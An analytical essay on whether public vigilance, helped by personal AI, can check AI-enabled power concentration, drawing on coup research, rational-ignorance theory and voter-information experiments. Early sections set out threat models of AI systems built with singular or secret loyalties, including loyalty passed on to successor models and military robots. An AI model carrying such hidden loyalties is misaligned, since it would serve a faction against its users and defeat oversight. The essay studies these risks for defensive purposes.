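# Can distributed public vigilance realistically check the concentration of AI power?

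## What is public vigilance supposed to do about AI power?

Public vigilance means ordinary people and their organisations watching the powerful, reporting abuses and acting on the reports. Newspapers, unions, campaign groups and voters already do some of this, unevenly and with limited time. Some writers on AI hope they will soon do it far better, because each citizen will have a personal AI, a system that answers questions and takes actions on one user's behalf. A citizen could ask a good personal AI what an emergency decree or a defence contract really permits, instead of hiring a lawyer.

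The same technology is the reason for wanting more vigilance. Power concentration means that a very small group makes the decisions that matter and others cannot check it. A power grab is a deliberate attempt to gain that control by illegitimate means, such as a coup or the dismantling of legal limits. Either can happen without the other. Rose Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that no single institution makes all the important decisions now, so a leader who successfully seized one government might still be far from that degree of control.

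### What there is to watch for

Today even a dictator needs other people. Soldiers have to obey the order, officials have to process it, and a workforce has to keep the economy going in the meantime. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar start from this fact in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which considers how AI company leaders, heads of state or military officials might use AI to seize a country. AI good enough to replace the soldiers, officials and workers would end the dependence. The three authors think this would raise the risk of a coup, even in established democracies, in three ways:

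- Leaders could staff an army or a civil service with AI systems that openly obey one person, which the authors call singular loyalty.
- Someone could build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the system's users. A chief executive whose AI systems already do the company's research could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would pass the trait on, until some descendant of it was running military robots.
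- A handful of people could keep for themselves the AI that is best at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

All of this depends on AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025. Singular and secret loyalties also depend on governments and armies using the systems. In episode *46* of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson was asked for a probability for the United States and gave 10%, a figure he called "very made up".

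The public could see much more in some of these cases than in others. Singular loyalty doesn't have to be hidden. In one scenario from the Forethought report, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first. The media protest and officials resign, but the courts allow it and the president goes ahead. A secret loyalty might leave nothing for an outsider to see, and perhaps little for an expert auditor. With exclusive access, what the public can see depends largely on whether companies and governments have to disclose what their best systems can do and who is using them.

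Hadshar's own survey covers more than coups, describing three routes to extreme concentration: power grabs, economic dominance, and "epistemic interference", or damage to the public's ability to understand what is happening. On the economic route, automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital, and AI companies come to supply most of the government's revenue, so governments lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens. In the extreme version, one company or country becomes richer than the rest of the world combined. Damage to understanding could come from secrecy, the pace of change, AI advice biased towards the company that built the AI, or persuasion campaigns tailored to individual members of Congress. She worries most about combinations of these routes, because wealth buys influence and a confused public is easier to exploit.

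The economic route is hard to raise an alarm about because much of it could be legal, and there may be no abuse to report. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties pick the candidates, with help from biased AI systems that large technology companies run. The candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and voters go along with it because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in.

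### Why an informed public might block it

The case for vigilance begins with the fact that almost everyone loses if a tiny group takes control, including most of today's elite and the staff and owners of every AI company that is not in the lead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections, as long as they don't know which of them would come out on top.

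In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), Davidson is hopeful because no small group has complete control at present. He says that if everyone knows the risks and what the steps towards a coup look like, and makes sure that nobody is taking them, people can "keep each other in check". He suggests monitoring the gap in capability between the leading AI companies, how far they share their best systems, how much of the government and the army runs on AI, and whether that AI has firm guardrails against breaking the law. His proposal doesn't leave all of this monitoring to the public, since he thinks detailed information about the most dangerous uses should go to a broad group of overseers and probably not to the general public.

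Awareness could do so much partly because of how coups work. On AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that officers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when the plotters make everyone expect it to succeed. They take the radio station and announce that they have won, and people believe them because nobody contradicts the announcement. Another tactic is to gather the senior commanders, tell them that they have all already agreed, and count on nobody objecting. Very small forces can do this. Hadshar's examples include the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

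An army can give in to a coup that most of its soldiers oppose if those soldiers don't know that the others oppose it too. They lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. On Singh's account, a technology that quickly gave a coup's opponents common knowledge would undermine what the plotters most need. This is the best historical support for the hope that public vigilance can check AI power, though it comes from coups in which human soldiers could still refuse.

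Hadshar gives the general argument in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a note she posted in April 2026. By epistemic interventions she means tools like those her colleagues describe in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). Her examples include software that traces where a claim came from, flags loaded rhetoric or tracks who has been reliable, and "guardian angel" assistants that help people make decisions they will not regret. She supposes that such tools work so well that everyone correctly understands their own interests. An aspiring autocrat could then no longer win a plebiscite or a legislative majority for removing the limits on his power, unless removing them really did serve most people. Courts and legislatures would also resist such efforts more firmly, because they respond to public opinion. Congress would be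 more likely to increase its own funding if voters could see that a better-funded Congress was good for them.

Hadshar borrows from Riedl and colleagues a list of four ways democracies decay. A strong party captures the legislature, as in Hungary or Turkey; a populist president overrides the institutions by appealing to the people, as in Venezuela; an executive takes power while the opposition is weak, as in Tunisia; or elites collude, as in Guatemala. An informed majority would stand in the way of the party and the populist. It is much less obvious that it would stop the executive or the colluding elites, who don't need a majority, and Hadshar grants both exceptions. In the executive's case, she asks why people failed to see it coming and organise earlier. That question is fair where the early moves were visible, as in the scenario of the president and his obedient civil service, but it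 has less force against a secret loyalty.

The order in which institutions fall also matters. Of the studies Hadshar cites, Boese and colleagues find that freedom of expression and civil society usually go first, while Sato and colleagues find that the separation of powers goes before media freedom. If Sato and colleagues are right, a country could still have a free press when its courts can no longer act on what the press prints.

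Hadshar, one of the idea's main advocates, wrote the note in half an hour and says she was deliberately making the optimistic case. She doesn't think everyone has to be well informed. Better research tools for journalists, or better forecasting for a few key decision-makers, could be enough to get some of the benefits. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she went further and conceded that narrower groups are probably more important checks than the public as a whole.

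Ben Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* makes the argument that gives personal AI the largest role. It imagines that everyone has an AI adviser and sets three conditions: people trust the advisers, the advisers deserve that trust because they reason reliably, and they share enough of their methods that people can trust one another's advisers too. If each adviser warns its user that some development is dangerous, it can also infer that everyone else is getting similar advice from similarly good systems. People therefore learn about the danger and, at the same time, learn that others know about it. Goldhaber calls the result a preference cascade, in which a supermajority publicly backs a position.

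Goldhaber was writing about an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI building better AI, and his argument applies less well to power grabs. Millions of advisers could examine the public evidence on whether an intelligence explosion is dangerous and reach the same answer. But they could not work out by reasoning alone that a particular executive tampered with a particular model last March, because somebody has to have evidence of it. Shared advisers might do a lot to make people believe a report and act on it together, but rather little to expose a hidden act.

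He raises many doubts himself, including flattery, bias towards the developers' interests, and the difficulty of telling truthful AI from AI that companies merely advertise as truthful. In a later piece, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, he adds the risk of fragmentation. If different models give different advice, some groups will hold back while others race ahead. Groups that would have gained by cooperating, as long as the others did too, then each do better by defecting.

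### Why people might fail to stop what almost nobody wants

Qureshi asked Hadshar why the vast majority wouldn't win if practically nobody wants extreme concentration. Hadshar answered that existing checks and balances developed over centuries, at human speed, and may not hold once somebody adds vast amounts of AI labour to the system. She gives several more specific reasons.

One obstacle is speed. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson says the danger could appear and be resolved, one way or the other, within a single four-year term, though elections would still have some effect because politicians think ahead to the next vote. Another obstacle is confusion. By default it will be hard to find out who has the best models, who has the most computing power, or what large actors have agreed in private, and an ordinary corrupt deal may look much like one that permanently shuts everyone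 else out. People will also be distracted by other issues, such as war, unemployment or whether AI systems deserve rights. Finally, some people will give up political power for money. If returns to capital become enormous, anyone who owns a little of it could grow rich, and Hadshar fears that many people would accept that trade.

She also thinks past behavior supports her view. Elites already fail to press for things plainly in their interest, and AI companies and governments already race for dominance even though the race may leave most of them worse off. But she accepts that people will fight hard when they can easily see what is going on and nothing else seems more urgent.

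Personal AI would help with some of these problems more than others. It could clear up confusion about public facts and remind a distracted user that something important is happening. But it can't read a contract that nobody has released or make a bribe less attractive. Hadshar expects the strongest models to stay in private or state hands, so citizens with good assistants could still face opponents with much better ones.

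### Five steps from an abuse to its defeat

The advocates tend to go straight from "everyone understands" to "everyone stops it". For vigilance to defeat an actual abuse, five things have to happen:

1. The abuse leaves a trace that someone outside the plot could see.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Others believe the report.
4. Enough people act, or a responder does. A responder is a body with the authority to act on an alarm, such as a court, regulator, legislature or electorate.
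5. The action has force, so that the abuse stops.

Plots that needed large staffs have failed at the first step. Davidson says that if an AI company told all its employees about a planned coup and asked them to keep quiet, it would backfire, because employees belong to the wider society and talk about remarkable things. A company that had replaced those employees with obedient AI would not have that problem. Secrecy does not protect the president with the loyal civil service. In that case, the public clears the first three steps easily but fails at the fourth or fifth. Distraction and bribery also do their damage at the fourth step. Personal AI could help most at the second and third.

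Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 70% of the time, given that the steps before it have succeeded. The whole chain then succeeds about 17% of the time. If personal AI enabled people to notice every visible trace, the chain would still succeed only 24% of the time. If people also believed every true report, that would rise to 34%. For the chain to succeed half the time, each of the five steps would have to succeed about 87% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones, and they would differ between a secret loyalty and an openly partisan army.

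This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats an abuse as a single event. Dismantling a democracy slowly takes many moves, and each gives the public another chance. Four independent chances of 17% each would give the public about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. But the chances would rarely be independent, because once a government controls the courts, every alarm that depends on a judge fails for the same reason.

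Plotters also have to complete a chain of steps. Davidson reached his 10% estimate in roughly this way, treating some steps as fairly likely and giving two others about a 40% chance each. He then wondered whether the estimate should be higher because a company and a government offer separate routes. Vigilance can also work by deterring plotters, without completing its own chain. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that leaders might only contemplate seizing power when they see a clear opportunity. A one-in-six chance of exposure and defeat could deter someone who is merely tempted, but it would do less to deter someone who expects the last step, effective public action, to fail. If public action is effective only one time in ten, the whole chain has at most a 10% chance of success, even if the other four steps are perfected.

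## Why do most citizens not keep watch, and does cheap AI change that?

An abuse can leave a visible trace and still go unnoticed if nobody is looking, and most people follow politics very little. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* quotes the political scientist John Ferejohn, who thought nothing about public opinion was more striking than how little political information most people have. The economist Anthony Downs argued that following politics takes time and effort and gives most citizens almost nothing in return, so people needn't be lazy or stupid to remain uninformed. AI might reduce the time and effort required.

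### What a citizen gains from knowing

Downs (1957) argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* that learning which party would serve her better helps a voter only if her vote decides the election, because otherwise the same party wins whatever she does. Her expected gain is therefore p × B, where p is the chance that her vote decides the outcome and B is what the better outcome is worth to her. If getting the information takes time and money worth C, it is worthwhile only when p × B is larger than C. Downs made the argument in words and concluded that for most citizens the information isn't worth even a trivial amount of time or money. Staying uninformed for this reason is called rational ignorance.

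In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated p for the 2008 US presidential election. Using state forecasts from a week before the vote, they multiplied the chance that a candidate would need a given state to win by the chance that the state would be tied if so. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In the four states where a vote mattered most (New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado), the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

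If the better candidate is worth $10,000 to our voter and her chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 60 million, her expected benefit (p × B) is a sixtieth of a cent. If she values her time at $20 an hour, ten hours of reading costs her $200. If a personal AI could inform her equally well in three minutes, that would cost her $1. She would still lose almost the whole dollar, and would need a personal stake of $60 million to break even. These figures also overstate the benefit of reading, since an uninformed voter who guesses will sometimes guess right.

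Making the AI cheaper would not give a selfish voter enough reason to keep watch. Downs saw that even free information takes time to absorb. If the voter's time is worth $20 an hour, a sixtieth of a cent pays for about three hundredths of a second, which is too short to absorb anything.

Downs's model excludes power grabs by assuming that the winners of an election never use their office to stop the losers from competing in the next one. If they did, our voter could lose much more than one election. But even if that made B a hundred times larger, p × B would still be less than two cents.

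Downs also gave four reasons why some people do become well informed. They may enjoy it, expect a very close election, want to influence other voters, or want to lobby the government. The last reason matters most for AI. A company with a billion dollars at stake in one rule has an enormous B, and it can talk to legislators directly, so its chance of affecting the result is far better than 1 in 60 million. It will follow that rule closely whether or not AI makes this easier.

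The same people can also pay to inform everyone else. Downs pointed out that persuaders supply only the facts that help their side, so anyone who can afford to spread information has more influence than their one vote gives them. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that AI billionaires such as the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation.

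### Voters who care about other people

Few people are as selfish as the voter in this example. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued in *Vote for Charity's Sake* (2008) that voting makes sense as a gift to everyone else. They put the expected value of a vote in a battleground state at $30,000 to $50,000, all of it going to other people. As the population grows, each voter's chance of deciding the election falls, but the total benefit of a good result rises at about the same rate because more people benefit, so the two effects cancel out.

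Science News' *Counting how votes count* gives a more modest example from the same researchers. If the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, the total benefit is $30 billion. A 1 in 10 million chance of producing that benefit is worth $3,000, and the average voter's 1 in 60 million chance is worth $500.

Someone who gives other people a tenth of the weight she gives herself would value that average vote at $50. She would not spend $200 worth of her time on getting it right, but she would if cheap AI reduced that to $1.

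| Voter | Value of voting correctly | Ten hours' reading ($200) | Three minutes with an AI ($1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, $10,000 at stake | a sixtieth of a cent | not worth it | not worth it |
| Gives others a tenth of the weight, average p | $50 | not worth it | worth it |
| Gives others a tenth of the weight, closest states | $300 | worth it | worth it |

Ten hours of reading makes sense for the average voter only if she cares about a stranger at least 40% as much as about herself. With the AI, the threshold falls to 0.2%. A great many people must fall between those two thresholds. This is the best argument that cheap AI could increase the number of citizens who keep watch, and it doesn't assume that people are unusually public-spirited.

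The size of p is less of a weakness than it seems. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) gives a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters. The proof assumes that the election has a single count, that the result is not a foregone conclusion, and that the distribution of likely vote shares has one peak. The electoral college is not a single count, though, and a voter in a state that always goes the same way has a far smaller chance.

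Motive is a bigger problem. The political scientist Morris Fiorina told Science News that people who vote to affect the outcome are deluding themselves, and that they actually get satisfaction or a sense of having done their duty. Edlin replied that voting to affect the outcome is still reasonable, whatever people's real reasons are. That may be enough to defend voting, but it gives voters little reason to become informed. People who vote out of duty, or for the pleasure of voting against someone, get what they want from voting even if they have read nothing.

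### Can an electorate know more than its voters?

Individual ignorance may matter less than Downs thought. Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, agrees that each voter in a large election will learn almost nothing, but argues that the result can still be better than a coin toss.

In his model, voters choose between two options without knowing which is better for them. A voter who learns nothing picks the better one half the time. She can raise her chance of being right to 1/2 + x by gathering information at a cost C(x). As the electorate grows, each vote matters less and x shrinks towards zero. But there are also more voters, and even a tiny x can swing an election to the better option if enough of them share it.

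Whether it does depends on the price of the first scrap of information. Martinelli works through several cases:

- If C(x) = x³, the first scrap costs almost nothing and the cost builds up slowly. With 1,001 voters, each is right only 53% of the time, yet the majority is wrong only 2% of the time. As the electorate grows, its chance of error falls towards zero.
- If C(x) = x², the cost builds up faster. The majority of 1,001 voters is wrong about 26% of the time, and adding more voters doesn't help.
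- If even the first scrap has a real price (formally, if the marginal cost at zero, C′(0), is above zero), voters in a large enough election learn nothing at all, and the result is a coin toss.

This makes small reductions in effort look much more valuable than they did for Downs's lone voter. Getting even the first piece of information requires opening an app and thinking of a question. A personal AI that mentioned a relevant fact unprompted would remove most of that effort, and Martinelli notes that when voters receive some information without effort, a large electorate becomes almost certain to choose correctly.

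However, his voters learn separately, and he warns that things would be different if they shared sources. Suppose all 1,001 voters took their answer from one AI model that was right 53% of the time. The majority would also be right 53% of the time, instead of 98%. A good model should do far better than 53%, but the electorate would still be only as reliable as the model, however many people voted. It would also share the model's biases, which gives a lot of power to whoever trains the model.

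Voters can share a bias without sharing a source. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in a 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, that voters' mistakes don't cancel out because people tend to make the same ones. If a common prejudice cuts each voter's chance of being right from 53% to 47%, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and a majority of 1,001 voters will be wrong about 97% of the time.

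Caplan's book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* explains where such mistakes come from. Unlike Downs's voter, who gets tired of searching for the truth, Caplan's voter actively avoids it. People enjoy some beliefs more than others, and they indulge the enjoyable ones when being wrong does them little harm, which Caplan calls rational irrationality. In his example, if one policy is $10,000 better for you and you vote for the other, your expected loss is $10,000 times the chance that your vote decides the outcome, which is practically nothing. The same person will check the evidence carefully before buying a house, because then she pays for her own mistakes.

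Caplan's examples are vivid, but he admits that they can't prove him right. In one, Stalin let ideologues destroy Soviet genetics but protected the physicists because he wanted the bomb. In another, ordinary people become noticeably less sure of their predictions when somebody offers to bet on them. His main evidence about voters concerns economics, and he only suspects that the pattern extends much further.

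If Caplan is right, making the truth easier to find with AI will not help much, because voters would have to want it first, and being wrong still has no personal consequences for them. If a popular president orders the government's AI systems to put his directives first, a supporter who likes to think that he would never abuse such a system can go on thinking so without suffering for it. She could even use her personal AI to find the best arguments against his critics.

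### What people learn when they do ask

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how chatbots affect people's political knowledge in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had recently asked one about current affairs or political issues, which works out at 13% of eligible voters. When the researchers asked people to list their sources of political information, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television.

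The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 other people. In the main comparison, 1,147 participants used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy). Before and after, they rated how much they agreed with a set of true and false statements. Doing the research made people agree more with the true statements and less with the false ones, and chatbots worked about as well as search engines. On the researchers' scale, the effect of doing research was 0.26 and the difference between the two methods was 0.02. The plausible range for that difference is −0.09 to 0.13, so one method could still be somewhat better.

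In the remaining trials, some participants used a version of the chatbot GPT-4o that was told to flatter their existing views or argue for one side. They learned about as much as people using the ordinary version. That is mildly reassuring, although the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* mentions other research from the institute suggesting that models are becoming more persuasive.

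People with a chatbot spent 17.9 minutes on the two topics, compared with 19.8 minutes for people with a search engine. At $20 an hour, that small saving is worth about 60 cents, far less than the $199 in the example above. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral, which are old by now, and a current model that can search the web and read long documents should save much more time. Still, these trials don't support the assumed drop from ten hours to three minutes.

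A more basic limit is that Luettgau and colleagues told the participants what to look up, so their trials measure what happens after someone asks a question but not how many people would ask one unprompted. The survey's 13% comes closer to measuring that, but it counts any question about current affairs, including idle ones.

Overall AI use has grown quickly since then. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who use AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who never do fell from 51% to 38%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey, lists search and work as the most common uses of chatbots. But someone can use a chatbot regularly at work without ever asking it what a defence contract permits. Americans also don't feel that they know more about AI itself. Quinnipiac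 University (2026) found that 45% thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about it in March 2026, compared with 47% in April 2025.

AI has made answers easier to get, but it has done much less to make people want them. A citizen won't ask whether a procurement rule gives one official control over the army's AI without knowing that the rule exists and suspecting that it matters. An adviser of the kind Goldhaber imagines could help by raising the subject unprompted. This would resemble what Downs called the stream of "free" information, through which people pick up some politics without deciding to, as when they chat with colleagues, read the newspaper in a barber shop or hear the radio on the drive to work.

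People might not keep such an adviser switched on. They can mute warnings that bore them, and a company selling assistants has little reason to annoy its customers. Caplan's theory also implies that many people would choose an assistant that did not challenge their favourite beliefs.

### Worry without priority

A lack of worry can't explain why most citizens don't keep watch, at least in the United States. In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported widespread unease about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) give the figures in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*: 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, only 8% said too slowly, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

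Those worries don't translate easily into votes. Few people in that poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. If a voter sees no difference between the parties on AI, B is close to zero on that issue, and learning more won't help her choose. Downs thought that when parties resemble each other, the incentive to become informed practically disappears.

Worry also doesn't make AI a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but 25% thought so and still did not put AI among their two most important issues. The other 2% or so make up about 7% of those who expect extinction, barely more than the 6% of all voters who put AI in their top two.

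"Don't care" is a bit strong, since an issue can come third on someone's list and still matter to her. People can also tell a pollster that extinction is likely without committing to anything, and Caplan calls survey answers cheap talk for much the same reason. The wording of the question matters too. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Fear of extinction also differs from fear of a small group taking control, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how closely people would watch for a power grab.

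Americans do pay attention to AI when it affects their own bills. Data centres became one of the most heated AI issues of the midterms, and The Star reports that 65% of Americans opposed having one built in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes another poll that found much less outright opposition, with 28% against and 37% in favour. But support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to people's energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. More people named electricity costs (29%) than job losses (21%) as their biggest concern.

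Downs's formula doesn't fully explain this attention. An extra $50 a month is $600 a year. For a selfish voter with a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the matter in a town of 10,000 voters, a year's savings are worth about 6 cents, too little to justify an evening at a council meeting. People in communities across the country have protested anyway. They could learn that their bills might go up without doing any research, and they could assume that their neighbours were angry too. A change in who controls a government's AI systems might not affect anyone's household budget for years, so citizens would have to hear about it from someone who was already watching.

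## Do people who learn of misconduct act on it?

Learning of an abuse only helps if people then act on it, and for most citizens the easiest way is to vote differently. Political scientists have tested many times whether voters do this in response to ordinary misconduct. Shortly before an election, they tell people how their mayor or representative has spent public money or done the job, and then look at the votes. Voters sometimes punish a bad record, but often they don't.

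### Six trials of telling voters privately

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa I, a set of coordinated trials in developing countries. The research teams agreed on their methods and analysis before they saw any data and promised to publish whatever they found. That promise matters because journals tend to prefer striking results. A planned trial in India, on politicians' criminal records, did not go ahead after a local political backlash. The other six did, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico.

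Each team gave individual voters accurate, nonpartisan information by flyer, text message or video within the two months before an election. In Brazil, Mexico and one of the Ugandan trials, the information was about irregularities in local government spending. In Benin it was about legislators' work in parliament, in Burkina Faso about public services, and in the other Ugandan trial about candidates' experience and policies.

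The same fact can be good news to one voter and bad news to another, so most of the teams first asked people what they already believed. In Benin, voters said whether their representative took part in parliamentary sessions more or less than other deputies. Voters went into the good-news group if the true record was better than they thought or confirmed their good opinion, and into the bad-news group otherwise. The teams then randomly chose who in each group would receive the information. Voters' beliefs were almost unrelated to the real records (a correlation of 0.05), so most people had a lot to learn from the information.

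Across 24,007 pooled observations, good news raised the incumbent's support by 0.62 percentage points (95% interval −1.95 to 3.19), and bad news raised it by 0.36 points (95% interval −2.80 to 3.51). Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, and no single trial found a clear effect on vote choice.

The trials could still have missed a small effect. They had an 80% chance of detecting one if the information changed about 5 votes in every 100. The interval for bad news includes a loss of 2.8 points, which could unseat an incumbent in a tight race but not one with a comfortable lead. The result doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers analyzed the data. They ran 18,886 versions of the analysis, and bad news had a statistically significant effect on vote choice in only 0.6% of the versions that tested for one.

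A companion book chapter, *Meta-Analysis* (Dunning, Bicalho and colleagues, 2019), found that people in the six trials learned a modest amount from the messages but didn't change their opinion of the politicians. By contrast, *Able and Mostly Willing* (Bhandari, Larreguy and Marshall, 2020) found that voters in Senegal immediately revised their beliefs when they received information about incumbents' performance.

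### When the audit was on the radio

The best evidence that politicians can lose their jobs when their misconduct is exposed comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each, to find out what had happened to federal money. It posted a summary of the findings online and gave it to the media. Because of the lottery, chance decided whether a town's report came out before or after the October 2004 elections. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared 205 towns whose reports came out before the vote with 168 whose reports came out after it. All had first-term mayors who could run again.

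On average, re-election rates were 3.6 percentage points lower in towns where the audit report came out before the election, a difference that could easily be chance. But this average combines mayors whose reports helped them with mayors whose reports hurt them. When the report came out before the election and found no corruption, about 53% of mayors were re-elected. When it found three violations, only about 20% were. In towns where voters didn't yet have the report, the rate stayed near 40% however corrupt the mayor was. In the researchers' preferred estimate, a report with two violations cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points, and one with three cut it by almost 14.

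These numbers depend on which towns and which model are used. The preferred estimate leaves out eleven towns with more than five violations and is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. With those towns included, the same model shows no significant effect. A more flexible model that keeps every town gives a 17.7-point loss for three violations, which is significant by the usual standard. Voters probably did punish corruption, but how much is unclear.

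Local radio seems to have mattered. Three reported violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 16.1 percentage points in a town with one AM station, but by only 3.7 points in a town with none. A clean report raised that chance by 17 points if there was a station to broadcast it. Nobody assigned radio stations at random, so these towns may have differed in other ways, but the pattern held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for literacy, income, population density and political competition.

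Rival candidates also spread the news. In the small city of Viçosa, the mayor's opponent publicised the audit with pamphlets and a large television screen downtown. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the auditors.

### Why voters reacted in one case and not the other

One of the Metaketa trials also took place in Brazil and told voters what auditors had found in their mayor's accounts, but it had no clear effect on their votes. The country and the kind of misconduct therefore can't explain the difference.

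The difference may be because the radio was public and the flyers were private. A listener who knows her neighbours heard the same broadcast may expect them to vote accordingly. Three of the Metaketa teams tested this by also giving some voters the information in a public setting. Good news then helped incumbents significantly, mostly because of a large effect in one country, but bad news still didn't hurt them.

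*Does the content and mode of delivery of information matter* (Arias, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test. Before Mexico's 2015 municipal elections, the researchers delivered leaflets door to door about mayors' misuse of funds. In some places, a loudspeaker also announced that leaflets were going out to the whole community. The announcement made people somewhat more aware that others had the same information, but it didn't change how they voted, and the experiment was large enough to rule out even fairly small effects.

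Information about misconduct seems to affect votes more when it reaches most of an electorate at once. Before Mexico's 2018 elections, an NGO called Borde Político bought Facebook video ads about irregularities in municipal spending. For *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 128 municipalities to have ads aimed at none, 20% or 80% of the electorate. Where the ads showed little or no wrongdoing, the incumbent's party gained 6 to 7 points in the targeted areas. The gain was 7 to 8 points where the ads targeted 80% of voters and 2 to 3 points where they targeted 20%.

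Some of the effect probably came from people talking to each other, because the ads alone can't explain all of it. Only about 15% of the adults they targeted watched at least three seconds. If nobody else had changed their vote, roughly two in five of those viewers would have had to switch to the incumbent's party. In the 80% municipalities, the party gained almost as much in areas where nobody was targeted, and the effects were larger where more residents were Facebook friends.

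However, the campaign was much better at rewarding clean mayors than at punishing bad ones. Parties with worse-than-average records didn't lose a statistically significant share of the vote. The researchers suggest possible reasons: the irregularities were smaller than usual that year, voters may already have known about them, and many swing voters had already settled on Morena, the new party that won elections across the country. A check on power has to be able to punish misconduct, and this experiment doesn't show that mass delivery can do that.

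The credibility of the source probably explains less about why some campaigns succeeded, although people do have to believe a report before they act on it. Most of the unsuccessful campaigns also relied on official records or independent audits. Dunning and colleagues found no sign that the information worked better on people who trusted its source, but they hadn't planned that test in advance.

The size of the surprise may matter more. Larreguy, Marshall and colleagues (2022) argue that voters who already think their mayor is corrupt have little reason to punish him when they read that he is. In their study, the Mexican leaflets increased support for incumbents' parties on average, because most people had expected worse. Brazilian voters also punished only mayors with more violations than the typical mayor. The pooled Metaketa data don't show that bigger surprises had bigger effects, but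 the trials measured surprise rather crudely.

Voters also need someone else to vote for. In the same Mexican experiment, *Information Provision, Voter Coordination, and Electoral Accountability* (Arias, Balán and colleagues) found that revelations about the incumbent could help voters in communities with dense social networks unite behind a less corrupt challenger, even if they thought better of the incumbent than before. In the Ugandan trial that described the candidates' policies and experience, the information moved votes towards the opposition.

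Arias and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2025 and called it "markedly mixed". The studies in which voters rewarded good performance and punished bad often used broadcast or print media. That fits the idea that reach matters, but a story that gets on the radio may also be more shocking, and rival candidates may be more eager to repeat it.

### When the offender belongs to your own party

Few people openly defend stealing public money, but weakening a court or a free press often helps one party, whose voters may then have to choose between their party and democratic rules. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how Americans make that choice. In August and September 2018, they asked 1,691 people to make 16 choices each between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' party, policies, age, profession and other details varied at random. In some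 pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed, or prosecute journalists who accused him of misconduct without naming their sources.

In Graham and Svolik's experiment, taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share by 11.7 points, from 50% to 38.3%. The loss was only 3.5 points when they limited the analysis to combinations of party and policy typical of real elections. With a loss that size, a candidate who would otherwise have received 55% of the vote would still win with 51.5%.

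Party loyalty accounts for much of this leniency. When the two candidates came from different parties and neither had done anything undemocratic, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8% still did. So only about 13% of those who would normally support their party's candidate abandoned him. Supporters of both parties were about equally lenient towards their own side. Graham and Svolik estimate that people judged violations by their own party's candidates roughly half as harshly as violations by the other party's.

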